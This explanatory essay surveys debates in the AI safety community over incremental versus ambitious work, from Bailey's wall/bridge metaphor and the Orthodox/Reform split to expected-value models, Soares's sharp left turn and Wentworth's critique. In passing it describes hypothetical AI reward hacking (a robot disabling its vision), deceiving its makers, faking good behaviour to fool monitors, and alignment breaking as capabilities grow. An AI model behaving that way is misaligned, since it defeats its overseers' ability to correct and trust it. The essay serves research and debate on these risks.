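# Incremental and ambitious work in the AI safety community

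## What do people mean by incremental and ambitious safety work?

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend that broad definition, and they also show that people in the field often work with a narrower one, under which safety means averting catastrophes from future, more capable systems. The argument over incremental and ambitious work goes on among people who use the narrow sense. (Research on present harms such as bias has its own community, usually under the name of AI ethics, and the two rarely mix: *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) puts over 80% of collaborations inside one or the other.)

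Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, illustrates the difficulty with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom, which has no other instruction, keeps fetching water until the room floods. A flooded room is recoverable, but people who expect a catastrophe mostly have in mind a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and that nobody could correct or switch off.

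The AI safety community is small. It includes research non-profits such as MIRI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, safety teams at companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, and a handful of donors. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the community to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list where a teenage Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. His later blog grew into LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers still publish and argue. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given effort, came to AI separately and brought money, chiefly through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also funds Justen's employer and is the main funder of Transformer, the news outlet that published *The perils of AI safety's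 insularity*. That article describes a field where researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work, live and socialise with the same few people.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that these overlapping circles form one "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, takes a warning about monoculture from their study. The community looks less uniform in Justen's account, which reports "open wounds" and persistent online attacks between people close to Yudkowsky and people close to Open Philanthropy. Both groups think powerful AI may well end badly, but they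 disagree about nearly everything one might do about it.

### The wall and the bridge

In March 2026 Jay Bailey, who works on standards for AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), published *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a short post on why people in AI safety make such different proposals. He suggests that some of them picture the work as a wall, which every brick improves, however high it already is. Others picture a bridge over a lake, where improvements start to matter only once the bridge reaches the far shore.

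Bailey's example of a brick comes from his own job, where he has written standards for Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluations. He gives a theory of change for them, meaning the steps by which he expects the work to reduce risk. He argues that aviation and rocketry have solid safety standards and a mature field of AI safety would too, so somebody should build them for evaluations. He grants that this doesn't fully explain how the standards help save the world, but on the wall view it doesn't have to, provided the work points in the right direction. Others in the field ask for more, such as the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who asked experts which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

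Bailey's example of a bridge is MIRI's open call for an international treaty. As Bailey understands it, MIRI asks for what it believes is necessary to solve the problem, even where a smaller request might be more likely to succeed. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) likewise writes that MIRI's objective is a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems), and that MIRI believes nothing less will prevent destruction. People in the field like to ask each other for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but Yudkowsky prefers to ask for the minimum policy that would be enough to prevent extinction. Someone who answers his question has named a threshold, the least progress that would prevent catastrophe, and can then judge every project by whether it has any chance of reaching that threshold.

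Here, incremental work means safety work that the people doing it expect to help a little, regardless of what else anyone achieves. Its advocates also call it marginal. Ambitious work aims at an outcome large enough to solve the problem or change its course, such as an international halt or a full understanding of neural networks. People with the wall view complain that bridge thinkers ignore or disparage small, useful jobs while "swinging for the fences". People with the bridge view think the work wall thinkers produce has negligible benefit, and that some of it may do harm.

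One reader of the post pointed out that a wall can have a threshold too. If the fence around a velociraptor enclosure has a gap, making the rest of the fence higher helps nobody. Another reader gave an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Suppose that really good interpretability tools would make many safety problems easy, and that researchers can make almost no headway without them. Then small improvements to today's tools achieve almost nothing, but once the good tools exist, every extra hour of work with them helps. Someone who believes this holds the bridge view now and expects to hold the wall view later. The two views therefore seem better understood as beliefs about where the field stands, which evidence could change, than as temperaments.

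Bailey's summary of the wall side's complaint pairs "marginal" with "unglamorous", as though the two went together. They often don't.

| | Attracts notice | Attracts little notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Calling in public for a worldwide halt to AI development | Drafting the rules by which inspectors would verify a treaty |
| Incremental | Publishing a modest improvement from a leading AI company | Writing standards for AI evaluations |

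Drafting verification rules is dull work that has value mainly if the treaty comes about. MIRI has people who work in this area. In late 2024, a member of its communications team listed a new Technical Governance Team among the institute's activities on the Effective Altruism Forum, and said the move into policy was much of the reason MIRI had looked quiet that year. Incremental research, meanwhile, can carry high status. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind drew alignment researchers in the early 2010s by offering more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. So someone can think the field undervalues drudgery without thinking it undervalues small gains, and vice versa.

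### Divides that run along other lines

Both technical research and policy work can be incremental or ambitious. MIRI spent most of its life on technical research, then reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that broad public communication and policy change had become its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. MIRI changed its field of work but still insisted on a decisive result. Other policy work is incremental, such as passing a modest disclosure law.

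Optimism and pessimism come closer to the real division, because people who think catastrophe very likely also tend to think that current techniques have almost no chance of working. But the commenters under Bailey's post separated the two ideas, arguing that the choice between wall and bridge depends on how much a little more effort reduces the risk, which can be a lot or a little at any starting level of risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 80% may believe that each good paper lowers it slightly, while someone who puts it at 20% may believe that nothing short of a treaty will change it.

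Disagreement about how dangerous AI is has been well documented, but it mostly divides safety researchers from other experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those from industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27, and safety researchers 1.57. These numbers are rough, because only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship, and nine in ten of the people Field emailed never answered. Still, they are consistent with the dispute over incremental work, in which hardly anyone on either side denies the danger.

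A person's employer doesn't show which kind of work they do either. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to superintelligence, divided the community into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually on the ground that someone will build it anyway, and Camp B wants no race. Tegmark warned against inferring a person's camp from company funding, and cited an employee of a top AI company who had told him that he would sign a public statement against superintelligence if he did not fear for his career. People in Camp A could also fall on either side of Bailey's distinction. One reply redescribed them as people who think the race is nearly impossible to stop and therefore try to make sure that humanity builds a safe superintelligence. A person could pursue that very large goal with a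 threshold in mind or one paper at a time. Outside the companies, the non-profit METR runs evaluations of frontier models, which is close to the work that Bailey calls a brick.

### How the split came about

For more than its first decade, alignment research was largely a search for a theory. In his 2001 technical agenda, *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked how to design a benevolent AI. According to Justen, Yudkowsky never found an answer that satisfied him. MIRI hoped in its early years to build such a system itself, and its researchers came to think that safe AI would probably require a far deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone had. If they are right, researchers can learn very little from a clever fix to an existing program.

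*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) took a different approach. It set out five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, and explained them through an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking the owner every time (scalable oversight). It also has to try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in a power socket (safe exploration), and notice that habits suited to an office could be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). The group, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking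 it could lead to imprecise speculation.

That November, Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, named the new direction "prosaic alignment", meaning research on how to align human-level AI built with existing kinds of machine-learning methods and no new theory of intelligence. He thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that engineers would reach human-level AI this way, and he argued that researchers could start the alignment work almost as well right away as after such systems arrived. In reply to anyone at MIRI who thought the task infeasible, he argued that firm evidence of infeasibility would itself be valuable, so this incremental work may serve the larger goal even if it fails. If the task were infeasible, humanity would have to rely on coordination, and AI researchers would probably want to see the evidence before they changed course.

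Christiano and MIRI also had different goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, whereas Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. More kinds of work look worth doing under Christiano's lower bar. But the two approaches were never sharply divided. In 2016 MIRI had its own machine-learning agenda, presented in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

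Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the two tendencies their best-known labels in November 2022, during a year at OpenAI. *Reform AI Alignment* borrows the names of two branches of Judaism to contrast an "Orthodox" branch, typified by Yudkowsky and MIRI, with a "Reform" branch that he thought included a large fraction of safety researchers in universities and industry. The fourth of the eight differences he listed is the closest to Bailey's distinction. Orthodox thinkers have little interest in safety research on existing systems because they consider the dangers of those systems trivial compared with what is coming. Reform thinkers see that research as one of the only ways to learn from the world which ideas are promising. Aaronson's slides for a 2023 talk with the same title summarize the Reform attitude in a motto, that whatever the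 worry, one should start where one can make progress.

Isaac Grosof, commenting under the post, added another argument for incremental work, which was that if risk-reducing techniques become standard across the industry now, they will already be in place when dangerous systems arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended the Orthodox side in the same thread, accepted the first four contrasts as lopsided but basically right and called the other four unfair. He agreed that feedback from reality was scarce, and said this was exactly why the Orthodox are so pessimistic, since humans have a terrible record of solving problems without it. He also asked how the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, could show anyone which methods would align an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Much of the later argument about incremental research depends on the answer to that question.

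Readers also disagreed about the labels "Orthodox" and "Reform". In the LessWrong thread *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, one reader welcomed the framing for clarifying long-standing divisions, and another thought it useful only for tribal warfare. The labels are also out of date. Aaronson's second contrast described the Orthodox as doubting the value of public outreach, but within eighteen months MIRI had made public communication its first priority. The labels are therefore poor synonyms for the bridge view (Orthodox) and the wall view (Reform).

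The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 spread the disagreement beyond the forums. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models, and Yudkowsky answered in *TIME* that a pause was not enough. People on both sides could still sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that year that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. But when Tegmark offered the 2025 statement against superintelligence to the chief executive of every leading American AI company, none of them signed. This served one of his aims, which was to show the public that there were two camps. Several people who replied to him objected that there were more than two. One proposed a third group, unsure whether alignment or a halt was the better hope, that would work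 to get both properly funded, but another commenter called this group "fake".

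## When is a small contribution worth nothing?

Suppose that a threshold amount of safety work, D, would prevent a catastrophe and that any smaller amount would fail. If D is 10,000 person-years and the field will have done 1,000 by the time superintelligence arrives, another 100 would achieve nothing, because 1,100 is still far too few. The extra 100 would also achieve nothing if D were 500, because the field would already have done enough. The extra work makes a difference only if D lies between 1,000 and 1,100.

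In practice nobody knows D, so contributors have to work with probabilities. Let F(z) be the probability that D is no larger than z, which is the chance that z person-years of work are enough. Someone who raises the total from z to z + a raises the chance of success from F(z) to F(z + a). The difference is the probability that D lies between z and z + a, and it equals the expected number of catastrophes the added work averts. Most such contributions change nothing, but a few turn failure into success.

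People with the wall view and people with the bridge view can both accept this formula. They disagree about the shape of F.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, worked out one answer in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He considered one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but people can estimate what it would cost, whereas they can't estimate the cost of the fusion reactor even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggested a rough test for this kind of ignorance, which is that one shouldn't put more than a 30% chance on the resources needed falling within any given tenfold range.

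Someone that ignorant should have beliefs that form a broad, smooth hump when drawn on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the difficulty by ten. Cotton-Barratt replaced the hump with a flat box, which is crude but easy to calculate with. The box amounts to a log-uniform prior, meaning that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, the box is ln(y/x) wide, and z units of work cover ln(z/x) of it. So the chance that z units are enough is

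F(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling the total then adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance of success, wherever the doubling starts. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, so the value of one extra unit falls in proportion to 1/z as the field grows. Cotton-Barratt got the same 1/z result from a different prior, the Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI.

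An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose researchers in a field have done 1,000 person-years of work and are considering another 100.

| Belief about the threshold | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform between 10 and 10,000, and nobody can tell whether the field has reached it | 1.4 percentage points |
| Log-uniform between 10 and 10,000, and people know that the first 1,000 person-years were not enough | 4.1 points |
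| A 10% chance that it is log-uniform between 1,000 and 10,000; otherwise the field has already met it or has no hope of meeting it | 0.4 points |
| Exactly 10,000 | 0 |

The 1.4 comes from ln(1,100/1,000) divided by ln(10,000/10), or 0.095 over 6.9. With the same prior, 100 person-years would have added 10 points to a field that had done only 100, and would add 0.3 points to one that had done 5,000. (Strictly, this prior puts a third of the probability on each factor of ten, so it narrowly fails Cotton-Barratt's 30% test. A really ignorant person would have a wider box and a slightly smaller gain.)

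Someone who holds much of the bridge view and is 90% sure that the extra work makes no difference still expects a gain of 0.4, only three or four times smaller than the 1.4. To expect zero, they would have to be certain that the threshold lies somewhere else. "Rounding down to zero", Bailey's summary of what bridge thinkers say about incremental work, is therefore hard to defend as a literal claim about expected value. But even if the gain is above zero, it is enough for bridge thinkers' purposes that the same hundred people could achieve more by working on something else.

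The gap between 1.4 and 4.1 depends on whether anyone could recognise success. A mathematician who has failed to prove the Goldbach conjecture knows that the work so far was not enough. This rules out every lower level of difficulty and makes the remaining ones more likely. Safety researchers mostly can't draw this conclusion, because nobody finds out whether a method would hold for a superintelligence until one exists. Even a clear failure can be hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who brainstorms approaches to a problem, where a failed attempt may mean that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. If most of the first 1,000 person-years went into one bad idea, that work rules out very little.

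Some problems are impossible. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's post asked how long to practise before expecting the levitation spell from Harry Potter to work. He replied that the model assumes the task is possible, so one should multiply its answer by the chance that it is. Failed attempts lower that chance. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be impossible or to have a difficulty that is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000 person-years. After 1,000 person-years of failure, the chance that the problem is solvable drops from 50% to 25%. The next 100 person-years then add about 1 percentage point to the chance of success, instead of the 4.1 points they would add if the problem were known to be solvable.

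### Where the curve is flat

Cotton-Barratt named an exception that closely fits the bridge view, a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes, say, 1,000 units of work. F is then zero up to 1,000 units, so a total below that is worth nothing, like half a bridge. An international treaty could plausibly be such a task, since it needs a minimum of drafting, verification and diplomacy whatever else is true. He also warned against estimating a problem's difficulty from its first few solved parts, because one remaining part may account for nearly all the difficulty. MIRI similarly complains that research on current models may be solving the parts that were never going to be the obstacle.

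A contribution can still be valuable when everyone knows the threshold exactly. The zero in the table assumes that the field stops at 1,100 person-years. If other people keep working, what matters is the total they reach by the deadline, which nobody knows either. Suppose D is exactly 10,000 and the others' final total is log-uniform between 5,000 and 20,000. There is then about a 0.7% chance that they finish less than 100 person-years short, in which case an extra 100 would complete the job. So a small contribution to a large, well-defined project can be worth about as much as one to a large, vague project, provided the well-defined project has a real chance of coming close.

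A comment under *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* used climate policy to make a related point. It compared an engineer who designs one part of a device for measuring gas in ice cores with the head of the United Nations secretariat that organised the Paris Agreement. Removing the engineer would do less damage, but without most of the thousands of people with jobs like the engineer's, there might have been no agreement. The commenter, who was playing devil's advocate for the wall, concluded that the field should do as many of these small jobs as it can, since nobody can tell which are dispensable. That conclusion seems too quick. The example shows that small jobs can be indispensable to a large goal when somebody is pursuing the goal and the jobs feed into it, and a bridge thinker could agree with that. It is little evidence for the value of small jobs that aim at no particular goal. The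 commenter also conceded that the Paris Agreement hasn't solved climate change.

### One problem or many

Bailey's main example of wall thinking is a drawing that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, posted online in 2023. It shows a probability curve over how difficult AI safety might be, from trivial to impossible. Research starts at the easy end and works outwards. Each advance makes things go well in a slightly harder scenario that would otherwise have gone badly. Olah called this "eating marginal probability".

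Olah's drawing is another form of F, and it contains a threshold. Each scenario has a fixed difficulty, and work that falls short of it fails. The drawing looks like a wall only because nobody knows which scenario is real. It also shows that an opponent has to dispute how the probability is distributed across scenarios. Yudkowsky can grant that Olah's researchers cover some of the probability and reply that the easy scenarios had hardly any to begin with.

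Small contributions can also add up steadily for a reason that doesn't rely on ignorance. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt turned from single problems to areas with a wide range of problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a set of related policy changes. Returns on a single problem are smooth only in expectation, and in hindsight they look like a long flat line followed by a jump. When an area has hundreds of separate problems, each with its own threshold, the jumps come at different times and add up to something like a smooth curve that people can observe. If AI safety is an area of this kind, small contributions do add up to steady progress.

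The value of a small contribution depends on how the problems in AI safety combine. Suppose there are ten, each with a 50% chance of being solved in time, and a project raises one of these chances to 60%. If each solved problem removes a tenth of the danger, the project raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. If survival requires solving all ten, the same work and the same papers raise it only from about 0.10% to 0.12%, a fiftieth as much.

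According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy wrote that it tends to treat the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, and cited a model of Cotton-Barratt's in which opportunities are independent of each other. With logarithmic returns, doubling the spending in an area halves the value of the next dollar. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used a different curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and on that curve a doubling cuts the value of the next dollar by only about 23%. The forum post suggests that such curves may be chosen mainly for mathematical convenience, so it would be a mistake to treat Open Philanthropy's default as evidence that AI safety has logarithmic returns.

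### Counting in odds

Yudkowsky thinks about chances of success differently. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) sets out his view in a dialogue between Amber, who has invested in a start-up that makes trading drones, and Coral, a security expert. Mr Topaz, who runs the start-up, sees no need to think about security until he has a working prototype. Amber begs Coral to give him a few tips anyway, arguing that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot to the people who need the drones.

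Coral answers that effort multiplies odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Mr Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, excellent advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but his chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project had a 15% chance, she could see the sense in looking for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise that project's chance to about 47%.

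The chance of success, plotted against the logarithm of the odds, forms an S-shaped "logistic" curve that is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Doubling the odds of survival adds about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance, about 1 point to a 1% chance, and half a point to a 99% chance. An optimist who starts at 50% and a pessimist who starts at 1% can therefore agree on how far a piece of research shifts the odds but disagree by a factor of about 17 on what it is worth.

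This curve is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's box. He started with a hump of probability on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of success follows an S-curve as work moves across the hump from left to right. The box's straight line approximates the steep middle of the S. Somebody who thinks the field is in the middle would expect roughly equal gains from each doubling, as Olah's picture suggests, while somebody who thinks it is far to the left would expect almost nothing from the next few doublings and a great deal from later ones. Starting from a 1% chance, ten doublings of the odds raise the chance to about 91%. The first doubling adds 1 percentage point and the seventh adds 17, so the early doublings look worthless individually even though the later gains depend on them.

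In 2022 Yudkowsky, who by then thought that humanity would almost certainly fail, proposed that people measure their contributions by the change in humanity's log-odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of survival and the chance of extinction. On that scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, and a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns about as much credit as one that raises even odds to two to one. He called this attitude dying with dignity. It is surprising from the best-known bridge thinker, since it credits every small improvement. But changing the unit can't make a small project matter more. Doubling a 0.001% chance of survival still raises it to only 0.002%, and the best available project is the same on either scale because log-odds rise whenever the probability does.

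The proposal was partly about morale, and on that ground it met resistance. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, accepted for the sake of argument that survival is very unlikely and that people should maximise its log-odds, but found the framing so depressing that it might get in the way. (In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one.)

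A pessimist who isn't quite certain has a further reason to value small improvements. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the odds against survival are a million to one, and gives a 10% chance that they are even. Work that doubles the odds of survival then raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points, and almost all of that gain comes from the case where the odds are even. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of reasoning. He warned in 2022 that people who plan around one hopeful assumption usually add more, and that after three assumptions with a one-in-ten chance each, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. That is a fair objection to acting as though the hopeful case were true. It doesn't apply to someone who gives that case only a 10% chance, so the 1.7-point estimate still holds.

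### Two ways to lower the risk

So far the calculations have treated safety work as a single quantity. A commenter under *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* split the problem in two, and in its simplest form the model is a product:

risk = r × c,

where r is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a race, and c is the chance of catastrophe if they do. Treaties and campaigns mostly aim at r, and alignment research at c.

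The risk is r times c, so the value of lowering either factor depends on the size of the other. If r is 90% and c is 20%, taking one percentage point off c lowers the risk by 0.9 points, while taking one off r lowers it by only 0.2. Somebody with those beliefs should do alignment research unless the same effort would take more than four and a half times as many points off r as off c. If c is 95% instead, a point off either factor lowers the risk by almost the same amount, and the choice depends on which is easier to reduce.

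MIRI's view differs most from the others on c. As the commenter understands it, MIRI thinks c is close to 1 for any superintelligence that people might build, unless they first meet very demanding conditions such as making humans smarter. Alignment research would then have to be extraordinarily productive to take even one point off c, whereas a treaty with a 5% chance of success takes nearly 5 points off the risk. The commenter contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In its more hopeful ending, the United States slows down and has time to try many models and strategies. On the commenter's reading, the scenario assumes that c is low under careful governance and high in a race, because racing leaves no time to study alignment. If so, r and c aren't independent. A partial slowdown that never stops anyone from building superintelligence could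 still lower the risk by lowering c, so it would be valuable to people who have no hope of a permanent halt.

Effort can also become more productive partway through. In the interpretability example from the same thread, good tools turn a bridge problem into a wall problem. F is flat until the breakthrough, after which people can solve a backlog of problems, each with its own small payoff.

Work before the breakthrough can have value even though it removes no risk itself. If good tools would allow later researchers to cut the risk by 20 points, and 100 person-years have a 1.4% chance of completing the tools, those person-years are worth 0.28 points. This estimate doesn't apply to a modest improvement to a method that can never become a good tool, however useful the improvement is in the meantime. People who expect a breakthrough therefore have a reason to be choosy about research beforehand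 and much less choosy afterwards, and perhaps to save some money for the later period. A lab could also switch from bridge to wall thinking within a year, even if only its view of the tools had changed.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

In all of these models, extra work can be useless but never harmful, because F(z) never falls as z rises. But critics say that some safety research speeds up AI development, and a small harm of that kind matters more to people who expect small benefits. Suppose two people agree that 100 person-years of research would also raise the risk by half a point. If one had put the benefit at 1.4 points and the other at 0.4, the first would still want the work done and the second would want it stopped. This may partly explain why accusations of harm come so often from people who already thought the work was nearly useless.

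If twenty research directions each have a 5% chance of being enough, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 64%. But if their failures are correlated because they all share a flaw, such as relying on behaviour that a deceptive superintelligence could fake, the chance stays near 5% no matter how many directions the field funds. Pessimists tend to expect shared flaws, so a long list of promising projects does little to reassure them.

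Nobody can check the prior itself, either. Humanity will face the transition to superintelligence once at most, so there is no set of similar transitions from which to estimate how hard it is. Cotton-Barratt hoped to learn something about the shape of such priors from the broad class of problems that people have solved, but that class by definition excludes problems that turned out to be impossible. In the log-uniform example, the value of the extra work depends more on the smallest plausible threshold than on the largest. Raising the largest from 10,000 person-years to 10 million only halves the value, from 1.4 points to 0.7, while raising the smallest from 10 to 1,200 eliminates it. Two people who disagree about incremental work would therefore learn more about why by comparing their easiest plausible scenarios than their hardest.

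## Why do advocates of large goals say incremental research will not help?

People with the bridge view tend to rule out the easy scenarios because they expect the methods that make today's AI systems behave well to stop working on far more capable ones. Nate Soares of MIRI argued this at length in 2022. Two years later John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favors theory, took Soares's conclusion as given and tried to explain why so many people continue research that he thinks can't help. Soares has also argued that extra researchers speed up alignment much less than one would hope, which would be a problem even if most of the research were useful.

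### The sharp left turn

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares reviews about a dozen plans for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can). He thinks most of them leave out the same difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond the tasks it trained on, but its alignment won't generalise as well, so many of the good properties developers trained into it will break.

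Soares compares training an AGI to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it gave them desires that led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Then people became clever enough to invent birth control, which let them satisfy those desires without having children. Much of what modern humans can do also comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, so natural selection had little influence over it. Soares expects an AGI to gain many of its abilities outside the training process too, where its developers can't correct its aims as they go.

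By his test, a plan addresses the difficulty only if it gives a reason why some desirable property would survive the turn. He thinks the plan to train AIs to be truthful fails this test. He attributes the plan to Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who modelled problems of unknown difficulty. The idea is that if AIs were generally truthful, people could ask them whether they were plotting to deceive anyone, and how to fix it, early enough to act on the answer. Even if that failed, the argument goes, a truthful AGI would make life a lot easier.

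Soares agrees that truthfulness would be nice to have, but asks how developers would get it into an AGI and keep it there. He compares this with a simpler task, building an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, but he thinks people have basically no idea how to aim an AGI at making it. Even if developers trained a system to make diamond-like things in many settings, he would expect it to do something else after the turn.

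Truth is a harder target for an AGI than diamond, because defining it requires accounting for the operators' state of mind, deciding which translations of an AI's foreign concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and deciding what an honest speaker may leave out. So anyone who could keep an AGI truthful would already know how to keep it aimed at a target of their choosing, which is the unsolved problem. They would still have to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

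Cotton-Barratt could escape this argument if he had grounds to think that truthfulness generalises more readily than other goals. Soares had heard him suggest it only when prompted, during an argument in person. (The Cotton-Barratt of the written exchange is partly imaginary. Soares made up most of the dialogues in the post, showed only a few of them to the people concerned, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans.)

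Soares is no more hopeful about research on current systems. One group wanted to teach image classifiers to ask a human about ambiguous pictures, make that an industry standard, and improve the standard until it could align an AGI. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the post, answered that handling ambiguous pictures and aligning an AGI are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. But Soares included asking humans for labels in his list of "shallow alignment ideas that are worth implementing". He thinks it would be a useful extra safeguard if somebody else worked out how to aim an AGI at all.

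Soares sees some value in incremental research. He says there is dignity in working on other real problems, and he fully endorses interpretability research while doubting that it will solve the central problem. He objects to how the field divides its effort. He thinks alignment is a problem of normal difficulty that hardly anyone is working on, and he compares the field to pandemic preparedness experts who ignore the true disaster scenarios and spend most of their effort on getting people to eat healthier food.

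Several people have replied that the turn may never come, or may be gentler than Soares expects. Soares himself wrote one version of this reply for a deliberately crude stand-in for Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two researchers who are more hopeful than he is. The stand-in argues that natural selection shaped humans without anyone trying to make them care about leaving descendants, whereas developers can look for signs of the problem and train against them, so a little cleverness might be enough. Soares answered that he had considered a range of clever ideas and could see how each would fail, and that saying the problem may be easy doesn't solve it.

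Another exchange concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. In one plan, developers train a system to read an AGI's knowledge and warn them when the AGI considers deception. Soares thinks that system would stop understanding the AGI once the AGI invented its own concepts. If it did keep up, it would go through a sharp left turn too, and would itself need aligning. One of the plan's defenders replied that Soares seemed to be saying ELK might be unsolvable, and found the discussion too vague to be helpful. The complaint is reasonable, because Soares describes how a plan could fail in a world with a sharp left turn but says in the post that he isn't trying to give full arguments for his views.

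One reply draws the opposite lesson from the evolutionary analogy. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) questions the assumption that whatever motivates a mind must be too complex for that mind to understand. Its author knows how oxytocin and similar chemicals work, knows that they evolved to steer his behaviour, and is happily married with a child anyway. If understanding a drive doesn't dissolve it, a fairly simple motive might hold in a mind much cleverer than the process that installed it. But he also says he has never become a sperm donor, though that would spread his genes very effectively, and this partly supports Soares. The wish for a family survived the growth of human intelligence, but people did not come to want the outcome that natural selection favoured. Developers, who can choose deliberately, would have to choose the drives they instil much better than evolution did.

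### Searching where the light is

Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth believes that most alignment researchers similarly choose problems because they are easy rather than because humanity's survival depends on them. He doesn't defend this claim, but refers anyone who doubts it to Soares's post and an earlier series of his own. He offers two mechanisms to explain why the field works this way.

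One reason advocates give is that the field tends to keep people who work on problems that yield visible results. Alice and Bob, two imaginary computer science graduates, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), comes to understand why it is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge them. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work has made humanity any safer.

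To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose fifty people start on hard problems and fifty on easy ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems give up, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After five years, about 95% of the people left would be working on easy problems, even though nobody had been lazy or dishonest.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select among ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. A thinker called Eliezer tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another, called Paul, has a view that could, if interpreted loosely, permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believed.

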